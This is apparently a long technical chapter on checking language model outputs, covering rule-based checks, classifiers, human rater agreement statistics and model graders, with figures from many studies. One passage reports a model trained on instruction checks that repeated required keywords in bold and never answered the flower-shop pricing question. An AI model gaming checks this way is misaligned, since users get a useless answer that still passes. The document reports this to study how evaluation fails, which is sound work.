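Checks that work well separately can also be impossible to pass together. Anand and Chattaraj gave GPT-5-mini eight instructions at once, one of which was to output valid JSON. It did, and therefore failed four of the others, including those for a section heading and a final summary line. Of the 231 pairs of instructions they tested, 15 were logically incompatible.

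Anthropic's remedy is to write one output for each task that passes every check. If nobody can write one, the checks are faulty. Xu and colleagues automated this by keeping only tasks for which a strong model produced, within eight attempts, a reply that passed every check. Even so, a later update to a checker affected three of their tasks, so developers should rerun the checks on the known good outputs whenever they change the code.

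### Surface features in place of the property

Loosening a pattern cannot fix a check that looks for the wrong thing. Dral and Samuylova suggest checking a healthcare chatbot for phrases such as "consult a licensed medical professional" to ensure safety and compliance. The check is sound if a regulation requires that exact wording, but it is a poor check on safety, because a reply that recommends a dangerous dose passes if it ends with the phrase, while "See your doctor today" fails.

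Lists of banned words have the same weakness. If a product description must not be negative, such a list could reject "you won't be disappointed" and accept "the handle tends to come off". Word count can also be a poor measure of conciseness, since a short text may still be padded.

The following check is meant to decide whether an email makes a request courteously:

```
function is_courteous(email):
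    words = the words of email, in lower case, without punctuation
    if words contains "stupid" or "useless":
        return FAIL
    if words contains "please" or "thanks":
        return PASS
    return FAIL
```

The check wrongly fails "Could you send me the report when you have a moment?", which contains none of the four words, and wrongly passes "Please stop making excuses and send me the report." The developer could add "could you" to the list of courteous phrases, but then "Could you be any slower?" would pass. If the developer banned "excuses", the check would fail "Please excuse the delay, I have no excuses." Each repair fixes one example but creates new errors, because courtesy depends on how the words are combined.

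For this reason, Xu and colleagues used code to check format and left most questions of tone and audience to model graders. The drawback was that replacing one model grader with another shifted a model's score by 5 to 9 points. Code would have given the same verdict every time, but that consistency is of little use if the code checks the wrong feature.

### Useless outputs that pass

Even a check that measures exactly what its author intended can pass a worthless output. One IFEval prompt is a question about who built the first artificial ice rink, to be answered in fewer than 487 words. The benchmark checks only the length, so "I don't know" and a wrong name both pass.

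Pyatkin and colleagues show an extreme case from a model trained to satisfy such checks. The task is to find the most profitable price cut for a flower shop. The prompt also requires at least 972 words, at least six highlighted passages, the word "interview" at least five times, and the keywords "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". The model's output repeats those five words over and over in bold and never mentions a price.

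The output doesn't answer the question, and another length or keyword check would not catch that. For the flower shop, code could compare the proposed price cut with the correct one. For most requests, a model or a person has to judge whether the output does what the user asked. IFEval and IFBench can skip this step because they measure only whether models follow the added constraints. A developer who copies their checks into a product also needs to check that the output fulfills the request.

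### Small trained classifiers

A trained classifier is a middle option between hand-written rules and a language model grader. The developer collects texts that people have labelled, for instance as polite or rude, and a training program identifies which features go with each label. The classifier then gives each new text a probability, which a threshold converts into a verdict.

In one of the simplest kinds, called logistic regression, each word has a weight. The classifier adds up the weights of the words in the text to get a sum *s* and converts it into a probability:

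probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose training has given "could" a weight of 0.9, "moment" 0.6, "please" 1.0, "stop" −1.2 and "excuses" −1.5, and the other words in the two emails a weight of 0. "Could you send me the report when you have a moment?" has a sum of 1.5, which gives it a 0.82 probability of being courteous. "Please stop making excuses and send me the report" has a sum of −1.7 and a probability of 0.15. With a threshold of 0.5, the first passes and the second fails, so the classifier corrects both of the word list's errors. It still ignores word order, which small neural networks can take into account.

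The threshold controls the balance between the two kinds of error. If the developer raises it to 0.9, the check will catch more discourteous emails, but it will also fail the first email above. The best setting depends on how much worse a missed failure is than a false one, so there is no general reason to prefer the default of 0.5.

A classifier can be fast and cheap enough to run on every output, and it normally gives the same text the same score. Its main weakness is that it tends to be less accurate on text unlike its training data. A classifier trained on customer complaints, for example, may associate "unfortunately" with anger and then fail polite refusals, many of which contain the word. The probability it reports is not a reliable sign of this problem, because labels given a probability of 0.95 may be correct 95% of the time on familiar text but far less often on other text.

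Irrelevant details can also change a classifier's output, as swapped place names did with Google's sentiment service in the CheckList tests. Published politeness classifiers carry the same risk, because their training text may be quite unlike a developer's emails. Before relying on one, the developer should label a sample of the assistant's outputs and use it to choose the threshold, then do both again after switching to a new model, whose style may differ.

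## Human graders and how far they agree

People supply the labels used to train a classifier and set its threshold. Graders often disagree about the same outputs, and the remedy depends on whether a grader was careless, the criterion was unclear or the graders hold different standards.

### Setting up a grading task

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, look for errors in the outputs of several language models. They worked as follows:

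1. They recruited native English speakers through the website Prolific and accepted only people with a 100% approval rating for earlier work.
2. The instructions asked a separate question about each type of error, such as whether the response repeats itself or contains false statements. They told raters to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google.
3. Each rater saw a request and two responses to it from different models.
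4. The rater answered yes or no to each question. A separate group rated overall quality from 1 to 5.
5. The researchers collected four ratings of each response, then took the most common answer for each error and the average of the quality scores.

To check that raters were paying attention, the researchers sometimes replaced one of the two responses with a response to a different request. Raters scored the replacement below the other response more than 97% of the time.

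Some properties need expert raters. For *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) hired six physicians to grade answers to patients' questions, after two pilots in which candidates had to explain large disagreements. Instructions can include anchor examples, which show raters what kind of output should get a given verdict. In *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022), raters read descriptions of texts at different points on the scale, with examples that met or failed each criterion.

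The form of the verdict matters too. Yes-or-no answers give a pass rate directly. A scale can record that one reply is a little curt and another insulting, but one rater's 3 may be another's 4. Choosing the better of two outputs avoids that problem, but the better one may still be unacceptable. Raters in *TuringAdvice* (2020) chose between a model's advice and a person's, and the majority of three decided.

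### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two raters each decide whether 100 replies are polite.

| | Rater B passes it | Rater B fails it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A passes it | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| Rater A fails it | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

They agree on 85 replies, but they would agree on many even if they gave out their verdicts at random, because both pass most of them. By chance, both would pass 0.88 × 0.87 = 76.56% of the replies and both would fail 0.12 × 0.13 = 1.56%, which makes 78.12% in total. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining gap the raters close:

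kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.85 − 0.7812) / (1 − 0.7812) = 0.31

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance, and a negative value is worse than chance. The low value here reflects a real problem for a developer looking for rude replies, who would get quite different lists from the two raters. Of the 20 replies that at least one rater failed, both failed only 5.

Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. If the raters split on the same 15 replies but both passed 43 and both failed 42, they would still agree on 85%, and kappa would be 0.70. Some researchers therefore use measures that estimate chance agreement differently. For the table above, Gwet's AC1, which Hosking and colleagues used, gives 0.81, and Randolph's kappa, which Bologna and colleagues used, gives 0.70. An agreement figure means little unless the report names the measure. The four counts in the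 table are more useful than any of the three measures.

A low kappa can reflect real disagreement even when one verdict is much more common than the other. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians who independently graded the same 50 items had a kappa of 0.47. The paper attributes this partly to such an imbalance, but AC1, which is less sensitive to it, was only 0.50, so most of the disagreement was probably real.

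Cohen's kappa is for two raters who grade the same items. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, even if some of them skipped items, and it can treat near misses as less serious. For a scale from 1 to 5, a common version squares the differences, so a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. The formula is:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

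Its values of 1 and 0 mean the same as kappa's. For ratings on a scale, researchers also use the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the outputs rather than from the raters.

### One name for several qualities

Raters can't agree on a property if they understand its name differently, and researchers use the names loosely. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) examined 165 papers from 2000 to 2019 in which people evaluated generated text. The papers contained 478 evaluations of single qualities, under 204 names. Howcroft and colleagues worked out what each evaluation had measured from the definitions and the questions put to raters, and arrived at 71 distinct qualities. "Fluency" stood for 15 qualities or combinations of them, including grammar, readability and resemblance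 to human writing.

For 279 of the evaluations, the paper gave no definition, and for 311 it didn't give the question that raters answered. Fifty of the questions mixed several qualities, such as how grammatical and readable a text was. A rater who finds a text readable but ungrammatical then has to decide which quality matters more, and raters may differ on that.

The count of 15 is uncertain because Howcroft and colleagues found the sorting hard. When nine of them separately labelled the same ten papers, they agreed little on which quality each paper had evaluated (alpha 0.12), although they had already rewritten their guidelines once. Agreement on the type of rating scale was better, at 0.39, up from 0.08 in an earlier test on other papers. The rewritten guidelines probably helped with scale type, but they could not supply missing definitions of the qualities.

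### Crowd workers and English teachers

*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) compares how crowd workers and three English teachers rated 200 short stories by people and 200 by GPT-2, a 2019 model whose stories often strayed from the prompt. Three raters scored each story from 1 to 5 on four qualities, two of which appear below. New crowd workers rated the human stories on each of three days.

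| Raters | Coherence, human stories | Coherence, GPT-2 | Relevance, human stories | Relevance, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, one story at a time | 3.92 to 4.11 | 3.82 | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.44 |
| Crowd, both stories side by side | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Teachers | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.82 | 2.54 |

On one of the three days, workers who saw one story at a time rated the human-written stories as no more relevant than GPT-2's. Many of them can't have read the stories properly. On average, 42% of the ratings came from people who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story, and one worker took a median of 13 seconds to read up to 150 words and give four scores.

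The teachers separated the two kinds of story clearly, but expertise may not be the only reason. The same three teachers rated both sets, a week apart, whereas each crowd experiment used different people. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle into the scale, while most crowd workers rated only one or two. Crowd workers also noticed the difference once they saw both kinds together. The teachers cost $187.50 for 200 stories, not much more than the $144 for crowd workers.

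The teachers often disagreed about individual stories. Their alpha for the coherence of the human stories was 0.14, no better than the crowd's alpha on its best day. Alpha tends to be low when nearly all scores are high, and all three teachers gave the same score to 25% of these stories, compared with 6.5% to 16.5% for the crowd. Still, at least one teacher differed on the other 75%. An average over 200 stories can be sound despite this disagreement, but a property check has to give a verdict on each output.

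### How confident wording hides errors

Raters who read carefully can still let one property influence their judgement of another. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to answer either confidently or cautiously. Crowd workers marked the factual errors, and the researchers checked 300 of the responses themselves.

| Style of response | Crowd workers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
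|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd found the fewest errors in the confident responses, even though these had the most. Cautious responses had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer factual claims. The researchers' percentages are rough because they checked only about 60 responses in each style and knew what they were testing, but neither problem could plausibly explain a gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.

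The attention test showed a similar confusion. When a response belonged to a different request, raters correctly marked it down for relevance, but they also reported more factual errors and contradictions in it, even though neither depends on the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a general opinion of a response first and let it affect their other answers. Raters also gave longer responses higher quality scores, until repetition became a problem.

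Asking a separate question about each property is therefore not enough if the same person answers all of them. A developer could give the questions to different raters or ask for evidence, such as the sentence that contains the error. The developer could also easily test for the problem by taking a shortened email that has lost the meeting date and showing half the raters a version with a warm opening and the other half a version without it. If fewer people in the first group notice the missing date, the friendly tone is affecting their judgement of the content.

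### Repeating published evaluations

If human ratings are reliable, a second team that follows the same procedure should get similar results. The ReproHum project set out to test this and found that most evaluations could not be repeated. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023, *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*) contacted authors about 116 papers and got replies for 39% of them. They obtained all the details they needed for 15 papers, or 13%. They chose six experiments to repeat and found flaws in five, some serious enough to make the conclusions unsafe. Of the 28 experiments they examined in detail, none had a training session for raters and only one had a practice round.

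The project then filled gaps in the procedures by agreed rules and went ahead. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, report eight repetitions, with very mixed results:

- In one experiment, people chose which of two outputs was closer in meaning to the input. Two repetitions, each with 120 raters, put the four systems in the original order. The best system scored 58 in the original and 57 both times afterwards.
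- In another, two raters looked for factual errors in scientific definitions. The three systems had error rates of 16%, 33% and 67% in the original, but 57%, 51% and 54% in the repetition.
- In a third, five raters scored the readability of questions and answers about children's stories. The order stayed the same, but every average fell by between 0.6 and 0.9 points on a scale of 1 to 5.

A developer who only wants to know which system is best could rely on the third experiment. But with a pass mark of 4, all three sources of questions would have passed the first time and only one the second time.

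The rule for combining ratings can also change a result. The error rates for the definitions count an error only if both raters found one. Counting an error if either rater found one raises the first system's rate in the original study from 16% to 38%.

The project repeated 26 evaluations between 2023 and 2025. Results tended to be more stable when there were more raters, when there were three or fewer possible answers, and when raters compared outputs instead of scoring each alone. Of the two least stable evaluations, one asked people to count contradicted facts and the other asked them to count redundancies. Judgements of conciseness, in which more than 200 raters compared pairs, had middling stability. These are only tendencies, because the evaluations differed in many ways at once, but they suggest that asking raters to count every redundant phrase in an email is a poor way to measure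 conciseness.

### Why raters disagree

Karpinska and colleagues separated the causes of disagreement by bringing two of the teachers together to discuss 60 cases in which their scores had differed most. The teachers first rated the stories again without seeing their old scores, and in about 20% of cases one of them contradicted their own earlier rating. Those disagreements were lapses, but others came from an unclear criterion. For example, one teacher had marked slang down as ungrammatical, while the other accepted it because it suited the story. After discussion they agreed on 80% of the stories, and in the rest one teacher was simply stricter than the other.

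The usual remedies help with different causes:

| Remedy | Carelessness | Unclear criterion | Different standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and practice | Helps a little, mainly by exposing people who don't read | Helps | Can get raters to apply one standard, once someone has chosen it |
| Anchor examples | Little effect | Helps most | Can show where the chosen standard draws the line |
| More raters | Helps if their mistakes are independent | Mixes several readings of the criterion | Reveals the split without settling it |

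If three raters each make a careless mistake on 10% of outputs, independently of one another, their majority vote will be wrong on only 2.8%. But if confident wording misleads all three, voting won't correct the error.

Raters who consult a language model are also not independent. Someone paid by the item may paste each output into a chatbot and submit its answer. An attention check may not catch this, because the chatbot can pass it. Agreement statistics can even improve, since two people who copy from the same chatbot will usually agree, although they provide only one opinion between them. In 2025, Belz and colleagues openly used language models as extra raters when human studies contradicted each other, so readers can tell which verdicts came from people. To look for hidden use, a developer could run the items through popular chatbots and check whether any rater's verdicts match one chatbot's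 answers unusually closely, including its mistakes.

Changing how much text people judge at once can improve agreement on an unclear criterion. Bologna and colleagues had physicians grade either whole answers or single sentences. Grading sentences raised agreement on medical correctness from 0.74 to 0.90, but lowered agreement on relevance from 0.71 to 0.32, probably because a sentence's relevance depends on the text around it. Agreement on whether an answer communicated the risks was poor either way, between 0.24 and 0.43. A rater judging this has to notice what is missing, which is also why it is hard to check that a shortened email keeps all the important information. Raters would probably agree more if they had a list of the important facts to look for.

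Training does not remove all disagreement between graders. *The Iron(ic) Melting Pot* (2023), a review of research on generated humour, cites a study in which raters had very different preconceptions about how well machines write, and training materials only partly corrected for this. *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022) used crowd workers who had passed a qualification test to look for two kinds of factual error in summaries. Their alpha was 0.56 for extrinsic errors, which add information not in the source, and 0.19 for intrinsic errors, which misrepresent the source.

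Experts can disagree because they want different things from a response. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 responses that GPT-5 and three other models wrote to people with mental health problems. The psychiatrists used the same rubric, but the intraclass correlations for its eight factors were only 0.09 to 0.30. Agreement was lowest on suicide and self-harm. Some of the differences were systematic, averaging up to 1.69 points on a 5-point scale. In interviews, the psychiatrists described different approaches: one put safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and a third gave more weight to culture.

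Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement could not resolve such differences. Three psychiatrists are too few to establish that, and another study provides evidence against it. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated conversations involving suicide risk with a rubric whose categories included "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm", and their agreement was about 0.77. The two studies used different material and scales, so the rubric may not explain all of the difference in agreement. A clear rubric can also produce agreement by requiring every grader to follow the same approach, even if that approach is wrong.

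The same people may agree well on one property and poorly on another. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 examples of emotional support from language models. Their kappa was 0.80 for how much a response soothed the user, 0.69 for how much it reframed the problem and 0.40 for how much it endorsed the user's view. A developer therefore needs to measure agreement separately for each property.

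Averaging over more raters makes scores more stable. If *r* is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of an average over *n* raters is:

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), eight to ten experts rated each simulated counselling session. On four qualities, a single expert's reliability was 0.20 to 0.26. If 0.23 is typical, the average of three experts' ratings would have a reliability of 0.47, and the average of nine would have 0.73. On a fifth quality, how the counsellor handled a client's resistance to change, a single expert's reliability was 0.03, and the average of nine would reach only 0.22. The simulated clients rarely resisted, so the experts had little to rate.

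Even a stable average score can fail to match any rater's opinion. If half the raters give a reply a 1 because it is too blunt and half give it a 5 because it is clear, the average of 3 suggests a mediocre reply. The developer should report the split or decide whose standard to use. For emails to customers, that should usually be the customers' standard, and what they find polite can depend on their background.

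### Gold standard or one more measurement

Many researchers treat human ratings as the standard for judging every other method. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of medical second opinions, keeps physicians as the main reference and says developers should validate a model grader against the physicians separately for each criterion. This makes most sense when the property depends on expertise that other graders may lack.

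*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, objects that researchers often treat human evaluation as a "panacea". They judge automatic scores by their match with human ratings, so errors in the ratings go unnoticed. Human references can be unreliable. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a study of hospital diagnoses, a group of language models agreed with the original expert panels more than a second human panel did. The second panel scored only 30 cases, so the comparison is rough, and the original experts may have been wrong in some of those cases.

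Which view is right depends largely on the property. Whether a reply is polite depends on how its readers take it, so the best available judgment is what most of the intended readers think. But raters can be wrong about factual errors, as Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers were about most of the errors in confident responses. If three raters pass a shortened email and a fourth points out that the meeting date is missing, the developer should check the draft instead of counting votes.

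## How a model is set up as a grader

A model grader has only its prompt to work from, so the developer has to include in the prompt the criterion, the material to grade and the form of the answer. Unlike a human rater, the model can't ask what a criterion means or go back to the original email.

### From prompt to score

The following prompt checks one property of a reply to an email:

```
Decide whether the reply below meets the criterion. Judge nothing else.

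Criterion: The reply declines the meeting that the email asks for.

Email: {email}
Reply: {reply}

Answer in JSON with two fields:
"reason": one or two sentences that cite the words you relied on
"verdict": MET, UNMET or CANNOT_ASSESS
```

Suppose the email asks for a meeting next week, and the reply is "I'm sorry, but I'm only available next week." The verdict then takes shape in four steps:

1. A program replaces the two words in braces with the email and the reply.
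2. The model writes its reason, that the reply offers the very week the sender asked for, and then the verdict UNMET.
3. The program parses the JSON and reads the "verdict" field. If it searched the whole answer for "MET" instead, it would pass this reply, because "UNMET" contains "MET".
4. The program records a 0. For an answer it cannot parse, it should ask again, since a formatting slip by the grader is not a fault in the reply.

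*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents an open-source framework that collects verdicts in much the same form. The developer has to decide how a "cannot assess" verdict counts. If an output meets two of four equally important criteria, fails one and leaves one undecided, it scores 0.67 when the program skips the undecided criterion and 0.50 when it counts that criterion as a zero. Skipping inflates the score of an assistant whose worst replies are also the hardest to assess.

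A model writes its answer from left to right, so its reasons can influence the verdict only if they come first. Putting them first doesn't always improve the grading. In *LMUNIT*, Saad-Falcon, Vivek and colleagues (2025) trained a model specifically for grading, and its average result on three benchmarks fell from 77.1 to 70.0 when it gave reasons before scoring. Further training on good and bad reasons raised the average only to 71.1. Rao and Callison-Burch describe the evidence on reasoning as mixed for graders in general, and warn that a model's explanation may be a rationalisation. The explanation is still useful to a developer reviewing failures, because it can show that the grader misread the email.

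### Four forms of the question

A developer can ask a grader about the same property in several forms. In this example, an assistant has shortened an email about a meeting and left out the date.

| Form | What the grader has to answer | Possible verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Does the new text keep all the important information? | No |
| Described scale | 5: nothing important is missing. 3: a reader would have to ask about one detail. 1: a reader could not act on the email. | 3 |
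| Choice between two | Which of these two shortened emails keeps more of the important information? | The second |
| Checklist | Does it give the date? The time? The place? Does it ask for a reply? | No, yes, yes, yes |

The descriptions matter because a grader told only to "rate from 1 to 5" has to decide what a 3 means. *PersonalPlan*, a 2026 paper on teaching programming, follows the same pattern as the table. Its graders' instructions describe concrete behaviour for scores of 5, 3 and 1, and leave 2 and 4 as steps in between. *PopAlign* (2024) uses a grader prompt for choosing between two outputs. The prompt offers five verdicts, from "significantly better" for one response, through a tie, to "significantly better" for the other. Each verdict has a short label in double square brackets, which code can find in the grader's answer.

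Some prompts are written to get a single score that covers many properties. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) uses a prompt that has GPT-4 score helpfulness and quality, and lists politeness as one factor alongside accuracy. A correct but curt answer could get the same score as a polite but wrong one, so the score is of little use for checking either property.

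A checklist avoids that problem until someone adds up the answers. Autorubric lets the developer give each criterion a weight, with negative weights for faults. It adds the weights of the criteria that apply, divides by the total of the positive weights and keeps the result between 0 and 1. Suppose keeping the date has a weight of 3, the place 2 and the greeting 1, while adding an invented fact has a weight of −2. An email that keeps the date and the place, drops the greeting and invents a fact scores:

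(3 + 2 − 2) / 6 = 0.5

An email that loses only the date also scores (2 + 1) / 6 = 0.5. If some criteria must never fail, the program should test them separately, because a weighted total lets minor successes make up for a serious fault.

### Scores between the whole numbers

Model graders tend to give the same few scores. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) noticed in *G-EVAL* that one number, such as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, often dominated. Models also answered in whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, so many outputs tied.

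The G-Eval method starts with a prompt that describes the task and defines one criterion, for example the coherence of a news summary. The model then writes evaluation steps, such as identifying the article's main points and comparing the summary with them. G-Eval adds these steps to the prompt, followed by the article, the summary and a form that ends in "Coherence:", where the model fills in a number.

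Before a language model produces that number, it assigns a probability to each candidate. G-Eval uses all of these probabilities, not just the most likely number. It multiplies each score by its probability and adds up the results:

score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + p(3) × 3 + p(4) × 4 + p(5) × 5

With invented probabilities for two summaries, this gives:

| | p(1) | p(2) | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Weighted score |
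|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 3.25 |
| Summary B | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0 | 2.70 |

Both summaries would get a 3 if the grader reported only the most likely score, but A's weighted score is higher. GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu and colleagues asked it for each score 20 times and used each score's share of the answers as its probability. Two 2s, twelve 3s, five 4s and one 5 would average 3.25, which is summary A's score.

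With GPT-4, the scores had an average rank correlation of 0.514 with human ratings of news summaries. The best earlier method, a trained neural model, reached 0.474, and word-overlap scores reached 0.205 at most. Neither refinement added much, since the correlation was still 0.502 without the weighting and 0.500 without the self-written steps. Weighting helped the weaker GPT-3.5 more, raising its correlation from 0.346 to 0.401.

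Weighting helps most when scores are used to choose between two outputs. Saad-Falcon and colleagues' grader, LMUnit, also computes a weighted score. On RewardBench, a set of paired responses with the better one marked, it picked the better response 91.6% of the time with weighting and 70.2% without. The unweighted result is probably lower because two responses with the same whole-number score cannot be ranked.

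The method also works for yes-or-no questions. The probability the model assigns to "yes" is the score, and the developer sets a threshold, as they would for a trained classifier.

The range of the scale has a smaller effect. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores that 12 graduate students and six models gave to 150 items from six benchmarks on three scales, all of which allowed fractions. Agreement between the average human score and the average model score, measured by the intraclass correlation, was 0.853 on a scale from 0 to 5, 0.805 from 0 to 10 and 0.840 from 0 to 100.

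That makes 0 to 5 a reasonable default, though 0 to 10 did best on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions. Each benchmark had only 25 items, so such differences could easily be chance. Agreement depended far more on the task than on the scale. On the 0-to-5 scale, it was 0.905 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing and 0.582 for judging summaries. The same model could also score the same summaries differently on different scales, so changing the scale, like rewording a criterion, means regrading the old outputs.

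A yes-or-no criterion is not automatically more reliable than a graded one. Rao and Callison-Burch tested both kinds on 100 chatbot conversations that a language model had written and labelled. Gemini 3 Flash matched the label for factual accuracy, a yes-or-no criterion, 87% of the time. On four criteria with graded levels, such as helpfulness, it matched exactly only 38% to 58% of the time but was within one level 85% to 93% of the time. Measured by kappa, its agreement on one graded criterion, naturalness, was 0.72, compared with 0.64 on factual accuracy. (The kappa for naturalness gives partial credit for near misses, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.)

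The choice of model made a bigger difference than any setting tested. Over all six criteria, Gemini 3 Flash matched 60.4% of the labels, GPT-5.4 nano 51.0% and the small, older Llama 3.1 8B 19.4%. Removing three graded examples from the prompt lowered GPT-5.4 nano's score by 2.7 points but raised Llama's by 2.1 points. A majority vote of all three models did worse than Gemini alone.

### One judgement or several

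People agree with each other more when they answer small, explicit questions before giving an overall opinion. Saad-Falcon and colleagues call such questions natural-language unit tests. One example is "Is the response succinct without omitting essential information?", which combines a test for brevity with a test for completeness.

In one experiment, 15 experienced annotators chose the better of two responses to each of 20 queries. Some had no guidance, some first rated both responses against a five-point description of quality, and some first answered four to eight tests that other annotators had written for that query.

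| Guidance | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 0.04 |
| Description of quality | 80% | 0.32 |
| Unit tests | 86% | 0.52 |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two raters. The improvement is large, but 20 queries is a small sample. Annotators with unit tests picked the response that passed more tests 89% of the time, so a test that missed something important would have misled them all in the same way.

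The same approach helped the model grader less. On RewardBench pairs held back from tuning, LMUnit picked the better response 91.6% of the time when it answered only "Is the response helpful?" Averaging its scores on eight general tests gave 91.0%. Accuracy rose to 93.4% only after the researchers used human choices to learn how much each test should count for each type of request.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares five ways of applying a rubric. The simplest puts the whole rubric into one request for a single score. Two others split the judgement into either a tree of weighted subcriteria or a list of items that the grader marks one at a time as 0 or 1. In the fourth, a model rewrites the rubric in more detail, and in the fifth, software tunes the prompt on artificial examples. The table shows the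 average distance between GPT-4.1's scores and expert scores, as a share of the scale, so lower is better.

| Material | One rubric, one request | Split up | Rewritten rubric | Tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 13.4% | 13.6% (tree) | 13.1% | 20.2% |
| Responses to harmful requests | 9.8% | 23.5% (tree) | 43.6% | 46.9% |
| Answers about biology techniques | 12.0% | 14.4% (list) | 12.9% | 12.2% |
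| Records of AI agents ordering DNA | 3.8% | 8.6% (list) | 13.3% | 18.8% |

The single request was best or nearly best every time, and it was also the cheapest. But this is weaker evidence against splitting than it looks. Dev and colleagues set the tree's weights using artificial examples, and they suspect this fitted the method too closely to them. Also, the expert score for the harmful requests was how many of three people said the model had complied, and a weighted tree of subcriteria can easily give a middling score to a response that all three would have marked the same way.

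The list of items did help smaller models grade the biology answers, which could require up to 22 points. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26.3% to 15.5%, and the errors of GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini fell by two to three percentage points. Small models probably miss parts of a long rubric. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did slightly better with the whole rubric at once. There were only 48 answers, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

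*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also found mixed results from splitting a grade into parts. It tested four models from 2024 and measured their agreement with human scores using a kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. On argumentative essays, scoring each trait separately beat a single overall score with all four models (0.56 to 0.46 with GPT-4o mini). On summaries, scoring traits separately did worse with three of the four, including GPT-4o mini, whose agreement fell from 0.33 to 0.09. A checklist of small questions did worse than an overall score with all four models on essays by learners of English, but better with three of them on summaries.

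Hong and colleagues' own method, Rulers, reached 0.71 on the argumentative essays with GPT-4o mini. It works in three stages:

1. A model turns the rubric into a checklist, which then stays fixed for every essay.
2. The grader marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites passages as evidence. Code checks the citations where it can.
3. A statistical model, fitted to 200 essays with human scores, converts the results to the human scale.

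The third stage gives Rulers information that the competing methods lacked. When Hong and colleagues fitted the single overall score to the same 200 essays, its agreement rose from 0.46 to 0.54, closing about a third of the gap with Rulers. Much of the remaining gap may come from Rulers' structure, but the statistical model can also learn from the human scores how much each trait counts, which is impossible with a single overall score. On summaries, Rulers scored 0.40 and the fitted overall score reached 0.37, a difference that could be due to chance.

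Splitting a rubric into separate checks therefore seems to help when the rubric is too long for the model, or when there are enough human scores to work out how much each part should count. Otherwise, an overall judgement often does as well. But all these comparisons measure how well a grader reproduces one overall verdict or score, and a developer who checks properties usually wants to know which property failed. Separate verdicts on the date, the time and the place show this and need no weights. In a survey by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 16 researchers and engineers identified an average of 7.4 kinds of error with unit tests and 3.2 with an ordinary model grader, although they knew which tool they were using.

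### Models that write their own criteria

A developer can also let the grader write the criteria. In a baseline from *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), the grader does this from the user's request alone, before it receives any response. It identifies the type of task, outlines what a strong answer would cover and lists likely failures, then writes four to seven questions that it can check independently.

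Having models write the grading criteria gives uneven results. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) found that models write understandable criteria that suit the task and apply them consistently, but score less reliably when the task depends on facts. Closed models such as GPT-4o agreed more than open ones such as Llama. According to *RubricRAG* (2026), models write weak rubrics when given only the request. Showing them rubrics for similar requests helps, but people still write better ones.

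Adding more questions can make a grader less accurate. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote eight test questions for each RewardBench request, LMUnit's accuracy was 81.8%, nearly ten points lower than with the eight general questions. With only the first of Claude's questions, it was 84.8%. The later questions were probably less important, but each counted as much as the first.

A rubric can also omit criteria it needs. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives an example in which a factual error goes unnoticed because no criterion covers it, and another in which a wrong answer passes because the criterion is too vague. Better grading cannot fix the first problem because a grader cannot apply a criterion that its rubric lacks, as *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) points out. A developer can let a model draft the rubric but should check it for such gaps before using it.

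### Whether checking is easier than writing

Ribeiro and Lundberg argue that grading a text is easier than writing one, so a model that cannot reliably write a good email may still be able to grade one. A writer has to plan the text and satisfy every property at once, while a grader can check the finished text one property at a time. For example, a model shortening an email must decide what to cut and how to join the remaining parts, but to check whether the shortened email still gives the date, it only has to look for the date.

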